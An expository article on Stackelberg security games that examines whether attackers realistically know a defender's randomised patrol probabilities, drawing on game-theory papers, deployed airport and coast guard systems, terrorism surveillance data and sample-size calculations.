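# Does the attacker know the defender's mixed strategy? A modelling assumption in security games

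## Security games and the assumption that the attacker knows the strategy

A security game is a mathematical model of a defender with too few guards to protect every place and an attacker who chooses one to attack. Game theorists and computer scientists use these models to plan police checkpoints, air marshal assignments and coast guard patrols. Because an attacker can learn and exploit any fixed routine, the solution is usually a randomised schedule, in which the defender draws a new assignment each day from a set of probabilities. The standard model, the Stackelberg security game, assumes that the attacker knows those probabilities exactly before choosing where to strike. Security planners have relied on this assumption since 2007, and researchers in the field were questioning it in print by 2011.

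### Targets, resources and payoffs

Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, introduced this class of games, and Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, set out the definitions in full. The defender has resources, such as dog teams or air marshals, to protect a list of targets, such as airport terminals or flights. Each target has four payoffs: one for each side if the attack meets a resource there (the target is "covered"), and one for each side if it does not. In an example from Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, the defender gets 5 if the attacked target is covered and −20 if it is uncovered, while the attacker gets −10 if it is covered and 30 if it is uncovered.

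The definition requires only that covering a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. One side's gain need not equal the other's loss, as it would in a *zero-sum* game. Security games as a class are *general-sum*, and the deployed ones are not zero-sum. An attacker may care about the propaganda value of a target, or about the cost of mounting the attack, when neither matters much to the defender. The payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether it is covered. If an attack on terminal 1 succeeds, the defender loses the same amount whether the dogs were at terminal 2 or terminal 3.

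A *pure strategy* is one definite choice, which is a complete assignment of resources for the defender and a target for the attacker. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and the assignment the defender draws from it on a given day is the *realised allocation*. A target's *coverage probability* is the chance that a resource protects it under the defender's mixed strategy. Payoffs depend only on whether the attacked target is covered, so this probability is enough to calculate both sides' expected payoffs from an attack on that target. For example, if the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between guarding targets 1 and 2 and guarding targets 2 and 3, the coverage probabilities of the three targets are 0.5, 1 and 0.5.

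With coverage probability $c$, an attacker who goes for Jain and colleagues' example target expects $-10c + 30(1-c) = 30 - 40c$, and the defender expects $25c - 20$. Half coverage still leaves the attacker with an expected gain of 10; the attack stops paying only at three quarters. (Real resources often come with constraints. An air marshal flies a tour and has to come back, so covering one flight means covering another. At Los Angeles airport each resource covers a single target.)

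A *best response* is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given strategy of the other player. In a game where neither player sees the other's choice, a *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other.

### Why being seen can help

Nash equilibrium is the usual solution when both sides move at once. It can give a quite different answer from a model in which one side moves first and the other sees that move. Korzhyk and colleagues show this with a very small game that has no targets or guards. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and the first number in each cell is the leader's payoff.

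| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players move simultaneously, the leader should play a, which beats b by 1 whichever column the follower picks. The follower can work this out, and picks c to get 1 instead of 0. The pair (a, c) is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the leader 1. The leader would much prefer the follower to pick d, but a follower who expects the leader to play a has no reason to.

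Now suppose the leader makes a *commitment*, meaning that it irrevocably fixes a strategy that the follower sees before choosing. Committing to b already helps, because the follower then picks d and the leader gets 2. Committing to a mixture is better still. If the leader plays a with probability $p$ and b otherwise, the follower expects $p$ from c and $1-p$ from d, so d is a best response as long as $p$ is at most one half. Against d the leader earns $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$, which rises with $p$. The leader therefore sets $p$ to one half, the highest value at which d is still a best response, and earns 2.5. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) approaches the same figure from below, since playing a with probability 0.49 earns 2.49 and the payoff approaches 2.5 as the probability approaches one half.

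All of this depends on the follower knowing the mixture. The follower picks d only because it knows the leader will play b at least half the time. If the leader adopted the same half-and-half mixture in secret and the follower, still expecting a, picked c, the leader would average 0.5, which is worse than the Nash equilibrium. Simply announcing the mixture would not work either. Conitzer points out that if the leader announced b, the follower would still pick c, because it can see that the leader would always gain 1 by going back to a.

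The leader's advantage also depends on the follower knowing the probabilities but not the outcome of the coin toss. If the leader tossed the coin first and then openly committed to the result, the follower would answer a with c and b with d, and the leader would average 1.5. Conitzer observes that randomising over which pure strategy to commit to can never beat committing to the best pure strategy, which here is worth 2, half a point less than committing to the mixed strategy.

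Committing to a pure strategy can be disastrous, as with rock in rock-paper-scissors, but committing to the right mixed strategy cannot hurt the leader in a two-player game, at least if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. This is because the leader can always commit to a Nash equilibrium strategy, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response to it. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved a more careful version of this result, in which the possible payoffs for a leader who commits are, taken as a set, at least as good as that player's Nash equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game.

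### Strong Stackelberg equilibrium

When the leader in the small game mixes half and half, the follower is indifferent between c and d, and the leader gets 2.5 only if the follower chooses d. The *strong Stackelberg equilibrium* (SSE) assumes that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour. In a security game, it is the defender's best commitment against an attacker who sees the mixed strategy, responds optimally and, among equally attractive targets, attacks the one that harms the defender least.

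That last clause seems suspiciously generous, and an example in *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) shows how much can depend on it. Two guards can each protect any one of four targets. The last two columns give each target's coverage probability in the SSE and the defender's expected payoff if that target is attacked.

| Target | Defender: covered / uncovered | Attacker: covered / uncovered | Coverage | Defender expects |
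|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / −1 | −1 / 1 | 1/2 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −1 / −2 | −4 / 2 | 1/3 | −1.67 |
| 3 | 0 / −3 | −4 / 4 | 1/2 | −1.50 |
| 4 | −2 / −10 | −5 / 10 | 2/3 | −4.67 |

The attacker expects exactly 0 from every target, so all four are tied. Under the tie-breaking rule, the attacker hits target 1 and the defender loses 0.5. If the attacker broke the tie the other way, they would hit target 4 and the defender would lose more than nine times as much.

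The standard justification for the tie-breaking rule, which Sinha and colleagues and Jain and colleagues both take from von Stengel and Zamir, is that the defender can usually induce the favourable choice by moving slightly away from the equilibrium. Here the defender could cut the coverage of target 1 from 0.50 to 0.49. The attacker would then expect 0.02 from target 1 and at most 0 from any other target, so it would strictly prefer target 1, and the defender's expected loss would be 0.51 instead of 0.50. This argument shows that the rule is harmless, but it relies on the attacker knowing the coverage probabilities almost exactly. Target 4 is still covered two thirds of the time, and an attacker who underestimated that coverage by just a fifth of a percentage point would expect 0.03 from it and would attack target 4 instead.

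### Where the model came from

Stackelberg games are named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, whose work on them dates from 1934. The textbook case is a firm that fixes its output before a rival does. Von Stengel and Zamir worked out the theory of commitment to mixed strategies in 2004, and in 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to compute the best mixed strategy to commit to. For each possible reply by the follower, their method finds the mixture that serves the leader best among those to which that reply is a best response. Each of these problems is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The method then keeps the best of the answers. The problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, when the leader is unsure which of several types of follower it faces. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) gave an exact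 algorithm for that case, DOBSS, which is fast enough for practical use.

DOBSS is the core of ARMOR, a scheduling assistant for the police at Los Angeles International Airport. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) reports that the police began using it in August 2007 to place checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and that November to assign dog patrols to terminals. Jain and colleagues report that by January 2009 the police had inspected 285,589 vehicles at checkpoints it scheduled. IRIS schedules air marshals on international flights from the United States, and the Federal Air Marshal Service put it into limited use in October 2009. *Game Theory for Security* (Tambe, Jain and colleagues, 2012) also describes PROTECT, which the coast guard has used in the port of Boston since April 2011, and says that every application deployed by then used the SSE as its solution.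 Game theorists still use the concept, and *Pure or Unstable* (2026) studies the leader's optimal commitments under the same definition.

### What the attacker knows in the model

Paruchuri and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the defender's mixed strategy but not the specific patrol plan the defender will follow. This is the *full-knowledge assumption*. At an airport, for example, the attacker might know that a checkpoint stands on road 3 with probability 0.4, but not whether one will stand there on Tuesday. This assumption is separate from the assumption that the attacker responds optimally, since someone can know all the probabilities and still choose badly. PROTECT, for instance, drops the assumption of perfect rationality and uses a statistical model of how people choose among options.

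The usual reason for assuming full knowledge is surveillance. Pita and colleagues model the airport police as the leader because potential attackers can watch the security arrangements over time before deciding where to attack. This is a good reason to avoid a fixed timetable, but a weaker reason to assume that the attacker knows the exact probabilities, because a watcher sees only a series of realised allocations.

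Korzhyk and colleagues, several of whom had helped build these systems, thought the worry was legitimate. Some attackers may act without gathering information about the defence, especially when the measures are hard to see (undercover officers, for example) and no insider is available to help. A model with simultaneous moves might then describe the situation better. But an attacker who cannot see the mixed strategy has to work it out, which requires knowing the defender's payoffs, whereas one who sees it can respond without knowing them. Korzhyk and colleagues thought the assumption that attackers know these payoffs was much harder to justify in practice, and suggested that this may be why the deployed systems use the Stackelberg version.

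The assumption might be false of real attackers and still make no difference, if the defender's best mixed strategy is the same whether or not the attacker sees it. Where it does make a difference, how much the defender loses by planning for the wrong attacker also matters. A defender who thinks the assumption is false might still plan as if it were true, out of caution.

In *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks*, Mutzari, Deb and colleagues (2025) cautiously assume that the attacker fully knows the defender's strategy, though this is especially hard to believe in their setting. The defender commits to a randomised plan for moving interceptor drones around a city, with instructions for a huge number of situations that may never arise. Mutzari and colleagues concede that surveillance alone would probably not reveal such a plan, but they keep the assumption because an attacker has other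 ways to learn it and planning for a stronger attacker may make the defence more robust.

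## What it means to know a mixed strategy

An attacker who has watched an airport for a fortnight and an attacker who has stolen today's roster both know something about the guards, but the full-knowledge assumption describes neither of them. Suppose the police have two dog teams for four terminals, and each morning they toss a coin to decide between covering terminals 1 and 2 and covering terminals 3 and 4. From least to most, an attacker might know:

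| Knowledge | In the airport example |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the strategy | The police have dogs |
| Some samples | Where the dogs stood on ten particular days |
| The coverage probabilities | Each terminal has a dog team on half of all days |
| The whole distribution | The coin toss between 1 and 2 and 3 and 4 |
| Part of the realised allocation | There is a team at terminal 1 today |
| All of the realised allocation | The teams are at terminals 1 and 2 today |

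In the standard model, the attacker knows the probability of each possible allocation of the defender's resources but learns nothing about which one is used on a given day. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) note in *Security Games with Information Leakage* that most Stackelberg models do not account for an attacker who sees even part of that day's allocation.

The order is only rough, because an attacker might glimpse the dogs at terminal 1 without knowing any of the long-run probabilities. The glimpse is most useful to an attacker who also knows the whole distribution and can therefore infer that terminals 3 and 4 have no dogs today. An attacker who knew only the coverage probabilities could not infer this, because the police might be choosing at random among all six pairs of terminals, which also covers each terminal half the time. In that case, seeing a team at terminal 1 would leave a one-in-three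 chance that the second team is at any given one of the other terminals.

### When the coverage probabilities are enough

Without a glimpse of today's allocation, an attacker who strikes one terminal once has no use for the difference between the coin toss and the six pairs. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, gives the short derivation. Let $p_e$ be the probability of allocation $e$, and let $e_i$ be 1 if that allocation covers target $i$ and 0 if it does not. If the attacker gets $v_i$ from target $i$ when it is covered and $u_i$ when it is uncovered, the expected payoff from attacking it is

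$$\sum_e p_e\,[v_i e_i + u_i(1-e_i)] = v_i c_i + u_i(1-c_i), \qquad c_i = \sum_e p_e e_i.$$

The probabilities of the separate allocations matter only through their sum $c_i$, the coverage probability. This is a huge saving. Ten guards can cover a hundred targets in about 17 trillion ways, but there are only a hundred coverage probabilities. (The defender doesn't need trillions of allocations either. Xu points out that a mixture of at most $n+1$ allocations can produce any achievable set of coverage probabilities for $n$ targets, so 101 would do here.)

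Knowing the coverage probabilities may not be enough when a game has several time steps. In *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021) study games in which the defender moves units between targets and catches the attacker if a unit visits the attacked target at any step. Suppose there are one patrol, two targets and two steps. The patrol could choose a target at random and stay there for both steps, or it could visit both targets in random order. Each target has a coverage probability of one half at each step under both strategies, but the attacker escapes half the time under the first and never under the second. Żychowski and Mańdziuk calculate the chance of escape by multiplying the chances for each step. That would give one quarter in this example, which is correct only if the patrol chooses its target independently at each step.

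Both of those patrols still follow a schedule fixed in advance. A strategy that reacts to events is far larger, because it needs an instruction for every situation that might arise. Suppose a patrol receives one of ten possible reports each hour for three hours, and after each report chooses one of three moves. There are 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 possible histories of reports, so there are $3^{1110}$ pure strategies, a number with 530 digits. A behaviour strategy is a more compact description that gives separate probabilities for the moves in each situation. *Double-oracle sampling method for Stackelberg Equilibrium approximation in general-sum extensive-form games* (2019) relies on Harold Kuhn's theorem that this description is equivalent to a mixed strategy if the players never forget anything they knew or did. But even a behaviour strategy has at least 1,110 sets of probabilities here,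 and someone who watches one patrol from start to finish sees it act in only three of those situations.

Deducing such a strategy without observing it is also hard. *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2021) cites Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer's proof that computing a Stackelberg equilibrium is NP-hard for two-player general-sum games played over several moves. Fast methods do exist for games in which each player chooses once from a list.

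### Being right and noticing changes

"The attacker knows the probabilities" can mean that the attacker believes the right numbers, or that the attacker's belief would change if the numbers did. For example, one commuter remembers that the bus leaves at 8:15, and another checks the live departure board. Both are right on a normal day, but if the company moves the bus to 8:05, only the commuter who checks the board will notice.

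In a Nash equilibrium the attacker is like the commuter with the good memory. The attacker best-responds to the defender's actual probabilities, and so behaves as if they believe the right numbers, but would make the same choice if the defender secretly changed them. Korzhyk and colleagues build this difference into their definitions. They define a Nash equilibrium as a pair of strategies, whereas their SSE pairs the defender's mixed strategy with a response *function*, which gives the attacker's reply to every mixed strategy the defender might have chosen.

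The four-target game from Sinha and colleagues shows how much that function can be worth to the defender. The coverage probabilities in its SSE leave the attacker indifferent between all four targets, and they are also the defender's only Nash equilibrium strategy. The attacker therefore has the same correct belief in both models, but the defender expects −0.50 in the SSE and about −1.32 in the Nash equilibrium.

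The reason is that the attacker in the SSE always attacks target 1. This can't happen in a Nash equilibrium, because a defender who knew the attack was coming there would guard target 1 every day and lose nothing. For the defender to be content with the original coverage, the attacker has to spread the attacks over all four targets in the ratio 24 : 24 : 8 : 3, and some of them fall on targets the defender cares about much more. In the Stackelberg model, the defender would also like to guard target 1 every day if the attacker kept going there. Commitment works because the attacker would see that change and go elsewhere, so the defender can't profit from it.

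An attacker who never observes anything can still use both sides' payoffs and the number of guards to solve for the SSE, find the right four probabilities and choose target 1. If the defender expects this, it does better to abandon the SSE and always guard target 1, but an attacker who expects that no longer wants to attack target 1. This reasoning can settle only at the Nash equilibrium, where the defender loses 1.32. The attacker knows the defender's strategy well, from theory alone, and the defender gets no benefit from commitment.

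The theorist does notice some changes. If target 3 became more valuable and everyone knew it, attacker and defender would both redo the calculation and arrive at the same new answer. But the theorist would miss any departure from the theory, such as a secret switch, a mistake in the schedule or a guard who regularly leaves early.

An attacker can also be wrong about the probabilities and still notice when they change. Żychowski and Mańdziuk simulate attackers with an "anchoring" bias, who see any set of probabilities as more even than it is. With the setting they use, the perceived probability is halfway between the true one and an even split. If a guard spends 80% of days at the north gate and 20% at the south gate, this attacker perceives 65% and 35%. If the defender changes the split to 60% and 40%, the attacker perceives 55% and 45%. The belief is wrong both times, but the defender can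 still influence it by changing the real probabilities, which it cannot do with the theorist's belief.

### What each side has to know

| | Strong Stackelberg equilibrium | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker must know | Own payoffs and the coverage probabilities | Own payoffs, the defender's payoffs and the defender's resources |
| The defender must know | Both sides' payoffs | The attacker's payoffs |
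| The defender must be sure that | The attacker would see a change in the probabilities | The attacker would not see one |

Strictly speaking, the attacker in the SSE also needs to know the defender's payoffs to break ties in the defender's favour, but Korzhyk and colleagues note that the usual slight shift in coverage removes that need.

Their main complaint about Nash equilibrium is that an attacker who observes nothing must know the defender's payoffs. This needs some qualification too. They prove that in a security game the defender's Nash equilibrium strategies are exactly its *minimax strategies*, which minimize the attacker's best achievable payoff. Finding a minimax strategy requires only the attacker's payoffs and a list of the defender's possible assignments. So in the four-target game, an attacker who doesn't know the defender's payoffs could still work out the coverage probabilities,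 given the number of guards and some confidence that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs.

The attacker does need the defender's payoffs to choose how often to attack each target. The equilibrium attack frequencies, in the ratio 24 : 24 : 8 : 3, are inversely proportional to what the defender gains from having a guard at the attacked target. An attacker who gets the ratio wrong loses nothing as long as the defender keeps to its minimax strategy, because all four targets then give the attacker the same expected payoff. The complaint is therefore a good reason to doubt that real attackers would mix their attacks in the equilibrium proportions, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could deduce the coverage.

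The defender needs the attacker's payoffs in both models, and this may be the least realistic requirement. Żychowski and Mańdziuk call it infeasible in the real world, where each side knows what a target is worth to itself but not its precise value to the opponent. Instead, for each game, they train a neural network on 5,000 simulated examples of a mixed strategy and the payoff the defender got from it, and use the network to evaluate new strategies. The defender no longer needs to know the attacker's payoffs or how the attacker chooses, but the attacker in their games still knows the mixed strategy, apart from any distortion such as anchoring.

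Xu, like Korzhyk and colleagues, thinks Nash equilibrium fits better when the attacker does little surveillance or cannot see the defender's measures. He adds the example of malware, which typically does not study a system's past behaviour before attacking it.

As a starting point for research, Korzhyk and colleagues propose a model for a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker will observe the mixed strategy. The defender chooses a mixed strategy, and the attacker sees it with probability $p_{\text{obs}}$ before choosing a target. The model reduces to the SSE if $p_{\text{obs}}$ is 1 and to Nash equilibrium if it is 0. For values in between, the defender's equilibrium strategy may match neither, though a strategy that is best in both models remains an equilibrium choice for every $p_{\text{obs}}$. The model still assumes that the defender knows $p_{\text{obs}}$. The attacker has to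 know it too, because an attacker who doesn't see the strategy must work out what a defender who expects to be observed with that probability would choose.

### When the attacker can see only part of the strategy

The usual argument from surveillance is about reputation. If an attacker watches the defender's choices every day, the defender can become known for playing a particular mixed strategy, even one that it would rather abandon on any given day. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, accepts this argument but points out that a reputation can cover only what outsiders can see. If a guard works each day at either one visible post or one of two hidden posts, the attacker can learn how often the guard is at the visible post, but not how the guard divides the other days between the hidden posts.

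Conitzer's model sorts the defender's pure strategies into groups that look identical from outside. The defender can commit to how often it plays each group but not to what it does within a group. A pair of strategies is then feasible if it has *no undetectable beneficial deviations*, which amounts to two conditions:

- The attacker is playing a best response to the defender's full mixed strategy.
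- Each pure strategy that the defender uses does at least as well, against the attacker's strategy, as any other in the same group.

The defender may be passing up a better strategy in a different group, because the attacker would see the switch. The feasible pair that is best for the defender is a *Stackelberg equilibrium with limited observation*. This is the defender's best Nash equilibrium if all the defender's strategies look alike, and the ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium if they all look different.

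His first example is another abstract game of rows and columns, with the leader's payoff first.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the players move simultaneously, the leader plays a, the best row against either column. The follower answers with B, so the leader gets 2. With full commitment, the leader can mix a and b equally. The follower is then indifferent and picks A by the tie-breaking rule, so the leader gets 6.5.

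Suppose that a and b look the same to the follower, and so do c and d. The leader would like a reputation for playing b half the time, but b is always worse for the leader than a, and the follower couldn't tell if the leader played a instead. The follower therefore concludes that the leader never plays b. The only other row that makes A attractive to the follower is d, and the leader has to play d at least half the time for A to be a best response.

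But the leader must also be willing to play d when it could secretly play c instead. Against A, the leader gets 5 from c and 4 from d. Against B, it gets 0 from c and 1 from d. So it is willing to play d only if the follower picks B at least half the time. Within these limits, the leader does best when it mixes a and d equally and the follower mixes A and B equally. The leader then averages 4.5 from a and 2.5 from d, or 3.5 overall. It would prefer to play a every time, but the follower would see that.

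In this equilibrium the follower has correct beliefs about the leader's whole mixed strategy, including the parts it cannot observe. But it would notice a change in that strategy only if the change altered how often the leader plays from the top pair of rows. The follower therefore has Stackelberg-type knowledge of how the leader mixes between the two pairs, and Nash-type knowledge of how the leader mixes within each pair.

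More visibility never hurts the leader in this model, but the benefit need not grow gradually. One of Conitzer's constructions can be read as a security game. Suppose the defender must guard exactly one of ten sites each day, and nobody can guard an eleventh. The defender gets 0 if the attacker chooses the eleventh site and almost 1 or better if the attacker chooses any other. The attacker gets 1 from an unguarded site among the ten, 0 from a guarded one, and 0.95 from the eleventh. The defender would like to leave one of the ten sites open as a lure. This fails if the attacker can see no difference between the guard's postings, because a defender who expected an attack on the open site would guard it. The attacker then goes to the eleventh site in every Nash equilibrium, and the defender gets 0. But if the attacker can distinguish even one posting from the rest, for example by seeing whether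 the guard is at site 3, the defender can build a reputation for never guarding that site and get almost 1.

A leader can also do worse when the follower observes less. Conitzer constructs games where the leader gets nearly the maximum payoff if the follower can tell all the leader's strategies apart, but nearly nothing if even two of them look alike. The leader's plan depends on mixing all of its strategies. One of the two that look alike always gives the leader a slightly higher payoff, so the follower no longer believes that the leader ever plays the other.

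These are extreme cases, and Conitzer also tested more typical ones by generating 1,000 games with random payoffs per setting. Most of the value of full commitment appeared once the follower could distinguish two groups of strategies. He had to use a variant with a trusted mediator who sends private signals to both players, because the original problem is NP-hard even when every group contains only two strategies. Because the payoffs were random, the games also lacked the structure of a security game, where covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

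## Whether surveillance can reveal the mixed strategy

Korzhyk and colleagues describe it as the "foundational assumption" of Stackelberg security games that attackers choose a target after surveillance of the randomised strategy. The reasoning is simple. An attacker can see where the guards are on a given day, and one who keeps a tally for long enough will know how often each target has a guard. In Xu's terms, the attacker observes the "empirical distribution" of the patrols, which is a record of what the defender has done so far. Getting from that record to the defender's mixed strategy takes five assumptions:

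- Attackers watch the defence before they act.
- Each day's allocation is an independent draw from a distribution that does not change.
- Attackers see enough of these draws.
- The protection is visible.
- Attackers draw the right conclusions from what they see.

In *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, An, Kempe and colleagues (2012) state most of these assumptions explicitly for the checkpoints at Los Angeles airport. In their model, each observation reveals which entrance roads have a checkpoint that day, the observations are independent, and the police do not change their strategy in the meantime. They drop the assumption that attackers see enough to learn the strategy, and suggest that an attacker might watch for 20 days and strike a week later.

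### What attackers do before an attack

There is good evidence that attackers watch their targets. An, Kempe and colleagues rely on the security expert Erroll Southers. His chapter *LAX* (2012) reviews past plots against the airport and describes an "intelligent and adaptive adversary" who tends to return to the same targets. Smith's *A Look at Terrorist Behavior* (2008) reports that an expert panel reviewed 60 terrorist cases in the United States and found surveillance and intelligence gathering among the most common preparations. Almost half of the terrorists lived within 30 miles of their target, so some may have passed it regularly without making a special trip.

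But an attacker can watch a target without recording when it is guarded. Smith describes a group of environmental arsonists known as "The Family", which did 85% of its known preparation in the last six days before an attack. That preparation typically included an inspection of the target. One inspection can show whether there is a guard that night, but not how often there is one.

Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues (2021), in *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors*, give the best figures on how much watching goes on. They used a database built mainly from federal court records, and could date the preparations for 272 completed, failed or foiled attacks in the United States between 1980 and October 2016. Surveillance was the second most common kind of preparation, after acquiring materials. They found 201 dated acts of surveillance, spread over 96 of the 272 incidents. So about a third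 of the incidents had any dated surveillance on record, and those that did had about two acts each. The groups differed a good deal:

| Group | Incidents with recorded surveillance | Acts per incident, where there were any | Planned in 20 days or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda and affiliates | 66% | 2.5 | 7% |
| Far left | 42% | 3.3 | 7% |
| Environmental | 40% | 1.4 | 50% |
| Islamic State | 23% | 1.6 | 29% |
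| Far right | 21% | 2.2 | 22% |

These numbers are surely too low. Court records miss visits that nobody noticed or that prosecutors didn't need to prove, and one recorded act may represent several visits. But the undercount would have to be enormous to make the full-knowledge assumption plausible. Even if every recorded act represented ten visits, plots with any surveillance would still average only about 21 samples.

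Attackers also have limited time. The median planning cycle was 108 days, and a quarter of the attacks took 20 days or less to plan. Half of the recorded surveillance took place in the last 43 days. Attackers also do not always work through a plan in order. Schuurman (2015) studied seven home-grown jihadist groups and individuals in three Western countries and found the run-up to an attack "multipronged and chaotic". Few such groups seem likely to keep a daily tally for months.

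### How many days of watching it takes

Suppose that all the other assumptions hold, and that the attacker gets one independent sample a day. Let $c$ be a target's true coverage probability and $\hat c$ the share of $n$ days on which the attacker saw a guard there. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the tally is wrong by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$P(|\hat c - c| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

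For 95% confidence the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which gives $n \ge \ln 40/(2\varepsilon^2)$, or about $1.84/\varepsilon^2$.

| To be within | Samples needed | At one a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 3 weeks |
| 0.2 | 47 | 7 weeks |
| 0.1 | 185 | 6 months |
| 0.05 | 738 | 2 years |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 50 years |

The 20 days of observation in An, Kempe and colleagues' example guarantee an estimate of coverage only to within about 0.3. In Jain and colleagues' airport example, the expected payoff from an attack falls to zero when coverage reaches three quarters. An attacker who saw a dog team at that terminal on 15 days out of 20 could conclude only that its coverage is between about 0.45 and 1, so the expected payoff from an attack could be anywhere from 12 to −10.

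Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it must hold for every value of $c$. If the true coverage is one half, an estimate from 20 days of observation falls within 0.2 of it about 96% of the time, and about 100 samples are enough to come within 0.1. Collecting 100 samples at one a day still takes more than three months, and the median plot took 108 days from start to finish.

Adding targets makes little difference if the attacker can see all of them every day. Estimating the coverage probabilities of four targets to within 0.1 each, with 95% confidence overall, takes 254 daily samples, and a hundred targets take 415. But an attacker who can watch only one place at a time would need 254 days for each of four terminals, or nearly three years in total.

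An attacker only needs to know which target is best, and this can be much easier to learn than the probabilities themselves. If a guard spends 80% of days at the north gate and 20% at the south gate, and the two gates are equally valuable, an attacker who watches for seven days has a 97% chance of seeing the guard more often at the north gate. The attacker would still have only a rough idea of the probabilities, but would know enough to choose the south gate.

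Learning the mixed strategy can also be much harder. If the guard spends 52% of days at the north gate and 48% at the south gate, the attacker needs about 1,700 days to identify the less guarded gate with 95% confidence. The two gates are almost equally good to attack, so the attacker has little reason to care which one is less guarded, but the attacker's choice may matter a great deal to the defender if an attack on one gate would do much more harm than an attack on the other.

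A defender who follows the model's advice creates near-ties, which weakens the surveillance argument. In Sinha and colleagues' four-target game, the SSE leaves all the targets tied, and the defender counts on an attack on target 1. Suppose the attacker keeps a 20-day tally. Missing one guarded day at target 1 makes it look better by 0.1, while the same mistake at target 4 makes it look better by 0.75, because the attacker has more at stake there. The target that looks best after 20 days is therefore much more likely to be target 4, the worst one for the defender, than target 1.

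The usual remedy for ties is to lower the coverage of target 1 from 0.50 to 0.49. To notice the change, the attacker must estimate the coverage to within 0.01, which takes 50 years of daily samples by Hoeffding's inequality and about 26 years by the less cautious calculation. The remedy therefore works only against an attacker who already knows the probabilities, because surveillance would take too long to reveal the change.

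### When an attacker would stop watching

Even an attacker with unlimited time might choose to stop watching early. *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues, 2013) models an attacker who decides after each observation whether to strike or keep watching. Each further observation carries a fixed penalty, which represents the drawbacks of delay, such as a greater chance of capture. The first few observations can change the attacker's decision, but later ones add little and carry the same penalty, so at some point further surveillance is no longer worthwhile.

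They prove an upper limit on the number of observations the attacker makes. Let $M$ be the largest difference, over all targets, between the attacker's payoff from a successful attack and from a failed one. Let $N$ be the number of possible allocations and $\lambda$ the amount each observation subtracts from the attacker's payoff. If the attacker initially considers all mixed strategies equally likely, the attacker strikes as soon as the number of observations exceeds $M/\lambda - N - 1$. With two dog teams, four terminals and Jain and colleagues' payoffs, $M$ is 40 and $N$ is 6. If each observation is a day of watching and subtracts 1% of $M$, the attacker makes at most 94 observations. The attacker could make 185 observations only if each subtracted no more than about half a percent of $M$. The attacker may stop well before reaching these limits.

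The risk of capture also appears in real cases. *Suspicious preoperational activities and law enforcement interdiction of terrorist plots* (2018) analyses American cases from 1972 to 2013 and finds that police were more likely to stop plots that involved surveillance. Part of this association may run the other way, because police who are already following a group will record more of what it does. But if surveillance even partly explains the arrests, the attackers who try hardest to learn the defender's probabilities are also the most likely to be caught before they can use them.

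Fare evaders can observe patrols much more easily. Xu mentions a deployed system that schedules patrols on metro lines where passengers must carry proof of payment. A commuter who makes ten trips a week will have 185 samples in less than five months, without making extra trips or taking any risk. These samples cover only the commuter's own line and usual hours, but those are what matter when deciding whether to buy a ticket. The surveillance argument is much more convincing for people who commit the same small offence every day than for someone who plans a single attack.

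### When the strategy changes

The calculations above assume that the defender keeps drawing from the same distribution. An, Kempe and colleagues defend this assumption because the defender doesn't know when an attacker is watching, and so can't change the strategy in response. That seems right, but defenders also change their strategies for other reasons, such as a new threat warning, a closed road or a cut in staff. If the police at an airport recalculate their probabilities every month, an attacker has to start counting again each time and gets at most 30 samples of each strategy, which guarantees an accuracy of about 0.25.

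The attacker may not realise that it has to. Suppose a terminal has a dog team on 80% of days for the first ten days, and on 40% of days from then on. A 20-day tally will come out at around 60%, which is wrong for both periods. (An attacker who has to fix a date far in advance, and can't tell which strategy will be in force, might reasonably use a long-run average. But learning that average means watching through many changes of strategy.)

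Frequent changes are not all good news for the defender, who loses the benefit of commitment if the attacker can't keep up with them.

The draws also have to be independent. If the police draw an allocation on Monday and keep it all week, 20 days of watching contain only three or four samples. An attacker who doesn't know this will trust the tally far too much. Other patterns help the attacker. If a dog team never visits the same terminal on two consecutive days, an attacker who sees it at terminal 1 today knows it won't be there tomorrow. The standard model leaves out this kind of knowledge as well.

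### When the guards are hard to see

Longer surveillance reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for guards the attacker fails to notice. Suppose a terminal has an officer on 60% of days, and on half of those days the officer is in plain clothes and the attacker doesn't notice. The attacker's estimate of coverage will settle at around 30%. With Jain and colleagues' payoffs, the attacker would expect a payoff of 18 from an attack whose true expected payoff is 6.

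Watching from outside can't reveal what share of the officers are in plain clothes. An attacker who knew it was half could correct the tally by doubling it. According to Xu, a defender whose past actions are hidden can't commit to a strategy at all, whereas in Conitzer's model of partial observation, the defender can still commit to whatever outsiders can see.

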